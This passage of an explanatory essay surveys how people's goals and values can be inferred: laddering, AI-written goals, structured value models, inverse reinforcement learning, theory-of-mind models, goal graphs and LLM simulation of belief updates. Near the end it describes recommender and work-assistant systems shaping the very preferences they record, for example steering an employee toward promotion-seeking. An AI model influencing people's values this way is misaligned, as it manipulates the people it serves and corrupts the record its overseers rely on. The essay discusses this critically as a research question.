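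A better test is to change what the reason refers to. If the man drinks coolers to stay awake for his wife, he should be more willing to drink beer when she is away for the week. If he sticks to coolers, his stated reason is incomplete or wrong, or he chooses them out of habit. Every link in a ladder yields a similar prediction. Laddering studies that only produce a map don't test these predictions.

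### When an AI system does the asking or the writing

AI systems can now hold such interviews with large numbers of people, and can also write people's goals. Chi, Rietsche and colleagues (2026) studied AI-written goals in *Optimized but Unowned*. They had 470 American adults write at least 100 words about the past year. Half then wrote three goals for themselves. The others received three goals that a language model had drawn from their reflections, and retyped them word for word. Two weeks later, 332 of the participants reported what they had done.

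| Measure | Wrote their own goals | AI wrote the goals |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the goals (1 to 5) | 3.70 | 4.69 |
| Goal reflects what I truly want (1 to 7) | 6.30 | 4.92 |
| Feeling that the goals are one's own (1 to 7) | 6.22 | 4.19 |
| Acted on at least two goals | 72.8% | 46.6% |

The quality score measured whether a goal was specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and tied to a date. Another AI model scored the goals, and human raters who checked a sample largely agreed with its scores. The AI's goals scored much higher, but people were less likely to act on them.

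Chi and colleagues attribute the gap to people not feeling that a goal is theirs when they haven't done the work of formulating it. In their analysis, this sense of ownership, measured on the first day, accounted for about a third of the difference in action, although the estimate was very uncertain. A simpler explanation for part of the result is that the AI may have chosen the wrong goals. People had reflected on significant moments of the past year, not on what they wanted next, so the AI's goals were guesses. People who wrote their own goals could also have picked something they were already doing, such as going to the gym, which would have made it easy to report an action two weeks later.

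To separate the effect of who writes the goals from the effect of what the goals are, researchers could ask all participants to name three goals in a few words, then have the AI write the full versions for only half of the participants. If that half still acted less on their goals than the others did, the AI's guesses about what they wanted could not be the cause.

Chi and colleagues also describe two 2026 studies by Schimpf and colleagues of AI helping people work out goals. In one, chatbots helped people write better goals and plans but did not make them more committed or more inclined to act. In the other, people who discussed career goals with an AI coach made more progress in two weeks than people who had no support, but no more than people who answered a matched written questionnaire. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from reflecting on the questions. Unlike the questionnaire,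 the coach made people feel accountable to someone.

### What words and behaviour can each supply

Suppose two women get vaccinated every October, one to protect herself and the other to protect her grandmother. An observer can learn their motives by asking, but he can't distinguish them by watching until something changes, such as the grandmother's death. He can also ask about ends they have had no chance to pursue and beliefs that no choice has yet tested. For example, someone who has never had the money or time to study music may still want to, even if nothing she does shows it.

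When two ends conflict, behaviour is better evidence than people's own ratings of how much each end matters. Both women might rate their health at 7 out of 7, but only one may be willing to lose a day's pay for a vaccination. Behaviour can also point to objectives that people forgot to mention, as it did with the man who stayed near his girlfriend. It can also contradict a stated reason, as it would if the second woman still went every October after her grandmother died.

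An observer could list possible goals based on what he has seen and ask the person which are hers. *Goals as a Representational Layer for Human–AI Collaboration* (Molinaro, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026) recommends something similar for workplace AI that keeps a graph of a person's goals. People recognise objectives that they fail to recall, so such a list should recover some that an open question would miss. But people also accept reasons that are not theirs, so the observer should let her answer unaided before showing her the list. He should also mix in a few plausible goals for which he has no evidence, as Bond and colleagues did with mentoring. If she accepts these as readily as the others, her agreement is poor evidence that any goal on the list is hers.

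## A proposal to infer a person's values from their other values

People care about far more things than their words and actions reveal. De Font-Reaulx does not want a scorpion in his bedroom, but he has never run away from one, so nobody could have learned this by watching him. People also have attitudes to many other things that have never happened to them, and to some that have never happened to anyone, such as new kinds of catastrophe. He calls the task of predicting these attitudes from the few that people reveal the *value generalisation problem*. The problem becomes more serious as AI systems grow more capable. A system that only chooses the next song needs to know only a listener's taste in music, but one that affects many parts of her life has to predict how she would value outcomes that it has never seen her encounter.

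Statistics can fill some of the gaps. Spotify can use data on what millions of other people listen to to predict whether someone will like a band she has never heard. De Font-Reaulx argues that this approach fails when a situation is very personal or has no precedent. Methods that learn from one person's behaviour have a similar limit. *MA-UITD* (2026) describes a way to infer what each of several interacting agents finds rewarding, and warns that recorded behaviour contains little evidence about situations outside the recordings. The method's estimates for those situations depend largely on its assumptions.

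His solution relies on the links between values. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom either, because it would threaten things the cousin almost certainly cares about, such as health. Given some of a person's ends and her beliefs about what leads to what, a system can infer how she would value things she has never encountered.

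### A flat model and a structured one

Suppose an AI system has learned that the woman in the flu example values vaccination at +10. A *flat* model stores only that number. A *structured* model stores her reasons: flu is worth −100 to her, and she believes vaccination cuts her risk from 15% to 5%. The table shows what each model predicts when something new comes up.

| What she considers | Her risk of flu, as she sees it | Flat model | Structured model |
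|---|---|---|---|
| The usual vaccine | 15% falls to 5% | +10 | +10 |
| A mask | 15% falls to 9% | No prediction | +6 |
| A mismatched vaccine | 15% falls to 14% | +10 | +1 |
| A mask after the usual vaccine | 5% falls to 3% | No prediction | +2 |

The models make the same prediction about the usual vaccine, so watching her get vaccinated in an ordinary year would not show which is right. The last row assumes she thinks a mask removes two fifths of whatever risk she has, so the mask is worth less to her after vaccination, when she has less risk left to remove.

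A system can also reason from means to ends. Suppose it knows only that she got vaccinated despite expecting a sore arm, which she values at −3. If she did this only to avoid flu, and believes the vaccine cuts her risk by ten percentage points, she must value flu at −30 or lower. A mask that cuts her risk by six points must therefore be worth at least +1.8 to her. The system can predict this from a single choice, but the prediction would be wrong if she got vaccinated mainly to protect her grandmother.

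The structured model still needs some ends to start from. The system can't infer whether she likes opera from how much she dreads flu. De Font-Reaulx rejects the common view in AI safety that human values are irreducibly complex. His argument shows that a system could derive many values from a few ends, but leaves open how few ends people have.

The structured model also assumes that people work out the consequences of what they learn. Participants in the apartment task often failed to do this when a path changed, so the woman might keep valuing a mismatched vaccine at nearly +10 for some time.

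### What is rewarding and what is valued overall

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from known rewards, while researchers use *inverse reinforcement learning* to try to infer a person's reward function from her behaviour. De Font-Reaulx makes two criticisms of how they use it to learn human values.

First, he says that researchers usually represent a person's values as a utility function, which records only how much she values each outcome. It can show that she values both vaccination and freedom from flu, but not that she values vaccination because it helps her avoid flu. Second, he says that they then treat this utility function as her reward function, although utility also includes the later rewards she expects. A system that observes her getting vaccinated might therefore infer that being vaccinated is rewarding in itself, and would have no reason to infer that she wants to avoid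 flu.

The second criticism is less fair to the method in general. Inverse reinforcement learning usually starts with a model of what leads to what, so a system could assign −100 to flu and nothing to vaccination. The difficulty is that her behaviour doesn't require it to. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out a proof that many reward functions produce exactly the same behaviour. Given one reward function *r*, an observer can construct others with the formula:

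r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(s) − β × (expected Φ of the next state)

Here *s* is a state, *a* an action and β the discount on later rewards. Φ can assign any number to each state. Suppose β is 1, and Φ is 15 before she decides, 5 if she gets vaccinated, 15 if she doesn't, and 0 after the flu season. Under the original rewards, her expected reward is −5 over a winter with the vaccine and −15 without it. The formula changes both to 0 and gives getting vaccinated a reward of 15 − 5 = +10. The result is the flat model, which makes vaccination better by the same margin as before, so no amount of data from ordinary winters could rule it out.

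A change in the world can help distinguish the structured model from the flat one. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a 2021 proof that an observer can recover someone's rewards, up to a constant, by watching them in two environments where actions have sufficiently different effects. In a year with a mismatched vaccine and the usual sore arm, vaccination has a total value of −2 in the structured model and +7 in the flat one. If she doesn't get vaccinated, the flat model is wrong. If she does, the flat model may be right, or she may be relying on an outdated value.

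### Inferring beliefs and desires together

De Font-Reaulx builds on *Bayesian theory of mind*, which models how people work out what others believe and want. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, proposed that observers imagine how a sensible person would pursue various goals and then ask which goal best explains what they saw. The general rule is:

P(beliefs and desires | actions) ∝ P(actions | beliefs and desires) × P(beliefs and desires)

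The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The last term is the *prior*, how likely the observer thought those beliefs and desires were before seeing anything.

In De Font-Reaulx's example, a man called Ben takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. Suppose an observer knows that Ben hates anchovies, and puts the chance that he wants them today at 2% and the chance that he wants tuna at 98%. Ben would pick this can 90% of the time if he wanted anchovies, and 5% of the time, by mistake, if he wanted tuna. Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.018 for anchovies and 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.049 for tuna, so there is a 73% chance that Ben has made a mistake. Without knowing that Ben hates anchovies, the observer would have concluded that he wanted them.

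*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) tested whether people reason like this. Sixteen participants watched animations of a hungry student looking for lunch. In one, he can see a Korean food truck from his office but walks past it to check a parking space behind a building. He finds a Lebanese truck there and goes back to the Korean one. Participants concluded that he most wanted Mexican food and had expected to find a Mexican truck, although none appeared.

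The researchers compared participants' ratings in 73 such scenes with the predictions of a full model and three simpler ones. The table gives the correlations.

| Model | Ratings of what he wants | Ratings of what he believed |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| He always knows where the trucks are | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| Walking costs him no effort | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Cues from his movements only | 0.62 | 0.77 |

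Leaving out false beliefs also made the model worse at predicting ratings of the student's desires. Movement cues predicted ratings of his beliefs as well as the full model did, but in a second experiment, where participants had to infer where the trucks were, the cues scored only 0.61 against the full model's 0.91. These results suggest that the model's inferences are much like those of human observers, but they can't establish whether the observers are right, because the student was an animation with no real desires to check against.

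The model also doesn't represent why the student has his preferences. If he likes the Mexican truck because it is the only one with vegetarian food, he should be interested in a new vegetarian truck too. De Font-Reaulx's extension would include that reason and predict his interest in the new truck.

### Desires with several parts

Velez-Ginorio, Siegel and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting actions by attributing compositional desires*, addressed a different simplification. In most earlier models, a person could satisfy a desire only by reaching one particular state. But someone who wants breakfast may be happy with a café or a home-cooked meal, and once she has eaten, she no longer wants either. The researchers therefore built complex desires from simple ones using *and*, *or* and *then*. For example, someone can satisfy a desire for "coffee and milk, or tea, then a scone" in three ways,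 because she can get the coffee and milk in either order.

Their model assumes that a person usually picks the easiest way to satisfy a desire, and that simple desires are more likely than complicated ones. Suppose an agent visits place A and then place C, and either order would take the same effort. Someone who wanted "A then C" would always go in this order, but someone who just wanted "A and C" would do so half the time. If the two desires seemed equally likely beforehand, the probability that order matters is 2/3 after this trip. If the agent takes the same route the next day, the probability rises to 4/5. Participants also became more confident that order mattered after seeing the route repeated.

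In the experiment, 33 people saw 19 routes and rated how likely three possible desires were for each. The model's predictions correlated with their ratings at 0.92, compared with 0.80 for a version that ignored effort. However, the three desires were always the ones the model ranked as most likely, so participants could not favor one it had ranked lower. The model also assumes that agents know everything relevant about their surroundings, an assumption that worked very badly in the food-truck scenes.

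Words like *then* describe the order of the steps but not the reason for it. Velez-Ginorio and colleagues point out that desires often get their structure from how the world works. Someone with a water gun wants to fill the tank, then pump, then pull the trigger, because the gun works only in that order. If he got a gun that worked without pumping, he would drop that step without wanting anything new. A system that stored only the list of steps would still predict that he would pump.

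### What a description of goals can express

Abel and Ho compare ways of describing goals to languages. A goal's *syntax* is the form of its description, such as a list of rewards or a logical rule. Its *semantics* is the description's meaning, which in their main example is a ranking of ways to behave.

Some languages cannot express certain goals. A *Markov* reward function bases each reward only on a person's latest experience. Suppose a woman is happy to cycle to work and back, or to take the bus both ways, but doesn't want to mix the two. If the state records only where she is, no Markov reward function can express this preference, because the reward for her trip home can't depend on how she got to work. If cycling home earns a higher reward than taking the bus home, then taking the bus out and cycling home is better than taking the bus both ways. If the bus home earns an equal or higher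 reward, then cycling out and taking the bus home is at least as good as cycling both ways. Abel and Ho describe a 2021 proof, by Abel and other colleagues, that every finite environment has some goal that Markov rewards cannot express.

In the commuting example, recording where her bicycle is would solve the problem. Other languages have more ways to express time built in. Temporal logic can require one thing to happen before another, and programs that output rewards, like those for the invented games described earlier, can express time and combine goals.

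Two descriptions can also mean the same thing but differ in usefulness. "Cook at home more" is close in meaning to "eat out less" but is a better starting point for a plan, because it is easier to think of one dish than of all the restaurants to avoid. A runner training for a marathon might add a reward for beating yesterday's time. She could then earn endless rewards by alternating slow and fast days, unless she also subtracts the same amount for slowing down. With that subtraction, the extra rewards cancel out over any cycle and her best plan stays the same. The formula that turned the structured flu model into a flat one uses the same kind of cancellation.

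This raises a question for de Font-Reaulx's proposal. If a goal's meaning is just a ranking of ways to behave, then wanting vaccination for itself and wanting it to avoid flu mean the same thing whenever they lead to the same ranking. The rankings match in an ordinary winter and differ only when the vaccine or the disease changes, so a language for human values has to cover how a person would behave if the world were different.

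### A goal graph that people can correct

In November 2026, Molinaro and colleagues proposed that AI tools for work should keep an explicit graph of each user's goals. When someone asks for a summary of a report, the best format depends on whether she is preparing for a meeting, drafting a proposal or introducing a colleague to the project. Today's tools often lack this information, so she has to explain it each time.

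The graph would describe each goal using up to seven questions: what, who, who else, when, where, why and how. "Why" links a goal to the broader goals it serves, and "how" links it to the steps for achieving it. The graph would also record whether a goal is active, completed or abandoned, how it has changed, and whether the user stated it or the system inferred it. Users could correct the graph.

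Suppose an employee has booked a course to learn software she needs for a client's project. If the client cancels, the tool could follow the "why" link from the course to the project and ask whether she still wants to go. She might, because the course also serves another goal, such as improving her job prospects. A tool that stored only "attend the course on Thursday" could not connect the cancellation to the course.

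The seven questions don't cover how much each goal matters or how likely each step is to succeed, so the graph could show which goals a change affects, but not whether the course is still worth a day of her time. Adding rough estimates to the links would make the graph more like the structured flu model, but would give her more to check.

Molinaro and colleagues acknowledge several other difficulties. Documents and messages show what a person has done, not necessarily what she wants to happen next. Researchers have few reliable records of people's true goals to test a system's guesses against, and people's own lists are incomplete. The graph could reveal a great deal about a worker to her manager, so the proposal calls for limits on who can see which goals. An AI system might also fail to act on the graph, even if it were accurate.

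### Opposite values that explain the same behaviour

Watching someone in more situations may not be enough to find out what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split a person into a reward function and a *planner*, which is whatever turns her rewards into behaviour, including her biases and mistakes. They proved that any reward function can explain any behaviour if the observer may choose the planner freely. The woman who gets vaccinated every autumn could fit all of these descriptions:

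| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| To avoid flu | Fairly sensibly, with some mistakes |
| Nothing at all | She would act this way whatever she wanted |
| To do exactly what she does at each moment | She always takes the most rewarding action |
| To catch flu | She systematically chooses what serves her aims badly |

The natural response of preferring the simplest description does not single out the first one. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that could produce each description. The second and third need little more than a record of her behaviour, so they are among the simplest. The fourth is about as simple as the first, because it just reverses both her wants and her way of choosing. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the first is more complicated than the second and third because it has to specify exactly how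 strong her biases are.

Links between values do not solve this problem. A system that began with the fourth description would put the value of flu to her at +100 and infer that a mask is worth −6 to her. It would predict her behaviour as well as before, but if it used these values to help her, it would expose her to flu.

Armstrong and Mindermann reply that people can judge what others want and when they are mistaken, and often agree, so they must share some assumptions that don't come from observation alone. A system also needs such assumptions, for example that people usually dislike being ill and usually do what they think will help. De Font-Reaulx treats the ambiguity as a separate problem from generalisation and sees Bayesian theory of mind, with its priors, as a partial solution. The result doesn't count against his proposal in particular, but it means someone has to choose the assumptions,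 and a wrong choice affects every value the system derives from them.

A milder ambiguity remains even if the woman is sensible. Vaccination is worth +10 to her if flu is worth −100 and she thinks the vaccine cuts her risk by 10 percentage points, but also if flu is worth −50 and she thinks it cuts her risk by 20. An observer who knows either her values or her beliefs can work out the other. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a study that inferred what professional tennis players believed about where to serve, on the reasonable assumption that they wanted to win. If such an assumption is wrong, a model based on it may fit everything a person has done and still mispredict what she does in new circumstances.

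Controlled settings reduce the uncertainty. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) reports that in simple games, one can infer the values behind a choice and measure how certain the inference is. Outside such games, a system may do better to keep several explanations than to pick one. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) applies this approach to an agent's model of the world, examining which actions remain possible given what an observer doesn't know. In the flu case, a mask that cuts the woman's risk by six percentage points is worth +6 if flu is worth −100 and +3 if it is worth −50, so it is worth offering her either way.

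### Can language models predict a person's beliefs?

The structured model needs a person's beliefs about cause and effect, including beliefs about things she has never considered. *Causality in the human niche* (Lange and Kording, 2025) argues that people build new causal models on the spot, often by analogy, such as by applying what they know about cups to bowls. It adds that formal causal graphs, the tool de Font-Reaulx suggests, handle such analogies awkwardly. For example, a graph of someone's health beliefs would not include scorpions until they were added. Language models are an obvious candidate for supplying these causal beliefs, because they have learned from a vast amount of human writing about what causes what. But a system also has to model what one particular person believes and how new information would change those beliefs.

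Pohl, Mehta and colleagues tested this in July 2026 in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*. They asked 391 people in the UK for their views on universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a five-point scale, read three Reddit comments, rated the statement again and ranked the comments by how convincing they were. This gave 1,173 pairs of before-and-after ratings. Six language models then simulated each participant, using the same comments, the participant's first rating and familiarity with the topic, and a profile based on demographics and a short personality test.

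| Model | Average error, in scale points | Average of human rating minus simulated rating |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 0.64 | −0.02 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.68 | −0.06 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.73 | +0.07 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.74 | +0.06 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.82 | +0.01 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.90 | +0.12 |

Only Llama showed a statistically significant lean in one direction. For the other models, this is a weak success, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. GPT-5 Mini, for example, had almost no lean but the second-largest errors. The models also changed their simulated opinions more often than people did, but by smaller amounts, and most of them gave too many neutral answers.

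When the models also had to predict people's first ratings, all six failed to match their final ratings. Demographics and personality were poor substitutes for people's actual first ratings. In further tests with three of the models, removing demographic and personality information from the profiles made no consistent difference. The models' rankings of the comments were almost unrelated to participants' own, with average correlations between −0.04 and 0.02.

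The wording of the statement affected some models in ways it did not affect people. Gemini's simulated participants lowered their support for a basic income by 0.54 points when the statement they rated favoured it, but by only 0.05 when the statement opposed it. Real participants lowered theirs by 0.43 and 0.36 respectively.

Larger models within a family generally made smaller errors, and newer models have come out since, so the best current ones may do better. The study also did not test de Font-Reaulx's proposal, because the researchers gave the models each person's opinion but not the reasons for it. Someone who opposes a basic income because she thinks people would stop working should care about a comment on employment, while someone who objects to the cost should care about one on taxes. If the researchers also provided these reasons and the models' rankings were still unrelated to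 people's own, that would be stronger evidence against using language models to fill in the links.

Pohl and colleagues also warn of *simulation drift*, in which errors build up as a model updates opinions it has simulated. A system that infers one value from another runs a similar risk if the first value was only a guess.

### Values that rest on false beliefs

An AI system that knew exactly what a person believed would still have to decide what to do when those beliefs were false. De Font-Reaulx describes someone who smokes only because he falsely believes that smoking has negligible effects on his health, and asks whether an AI system should help him smoke.

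Suppose he values the pleasure of smoking at +5 and a serious lung disease at −100. He thinks smoking doesn't affect his risk of the disease, so its total value to him is +5. Suppose it actually raises his risk by 15 percentage points. If he knew this, he would value smoking at 5 − 15 = −10. A structured model can calculate both numbers, while a flat model contains only the +5 and doesn't represent the mistaken belief it depends on.

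De Font-Reaulx leaves open which number the system should act on. The system could often avoid the choice by telling the person the facts, because if he accepts them, the two numbers will match. Refusing to help without explaining why would leave his mistake in place, and silently handing him the cigarettes would treat his belief as well founded.

But he may not accept the facts. As in Rosenberg's hypnosis experiments, his belief may follow from his feelings, so that he thinks smoking is harmless because he enjoys it. He may also accept the facts and keep smoking, because he enjoys it more than the system estimated or because he is addicted. The system's beliefs may also be wrong. The case for correcting him is strong because the evidence about smoking is overwhelming, but it would be much weaker if the disagreement were about whether a new job would make him happy.

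### Systems that shape the goals they record

Correcting a false belief changes what a person values, and AI systems can also change people's values in less welcome ways. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that people partly form their preferences through interaction, including with the systems that are supposed to learn them. They note that even asking about preferences can change them, and that a weekend of YouTube recommendations can turn a casual listener of a band into an obsessed fan. A system that then recorded her devotion to the band would be recording a preference it had helped create.

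A goal graph could do the same. Suppose a work assistant notices that an employee often stays late and infers that she wants a promotion. It starts suggesting tasks that would impress her manager, and she accepts some of them because they are at the top of her list. The assistant takes this as confirmation and suggests more.

The proposal by Molinaro and colleagues offers some protection, because the graph would mark the promotion as the assistant's guess until she endorsed it. But endorsement is a limited safeguard, because the choice blindness experiments found that people will accept and defend answers they never gave. A stronger check would be to stop the suggestions for a few randomly chosen weeks and see whether she still did things that would help her get promoted.

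Kanwal and Tran want designers to control how AI systems influence people's preferences over time. They think a person's values should develop in ways that are coherent, well informed and free from manipulation, and that she endorses on reflection. These standards are reasonable but hard to measure, and a system that steered people towards them would have more power over their values than one that only recorded them.

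A structured record would at least make some kinds of influence easier to see. If the assistant truthfully tells the employee that a course rarely leads to promotion, it changes her belief about a causal link, and she can check the claim. If months of its suggestions make promotion matter more to her, it has changed an end, and there may be no fact for her to check. A flat record of what she wants would show only that her interest in the course had fallen or her interest in promotion had risen.
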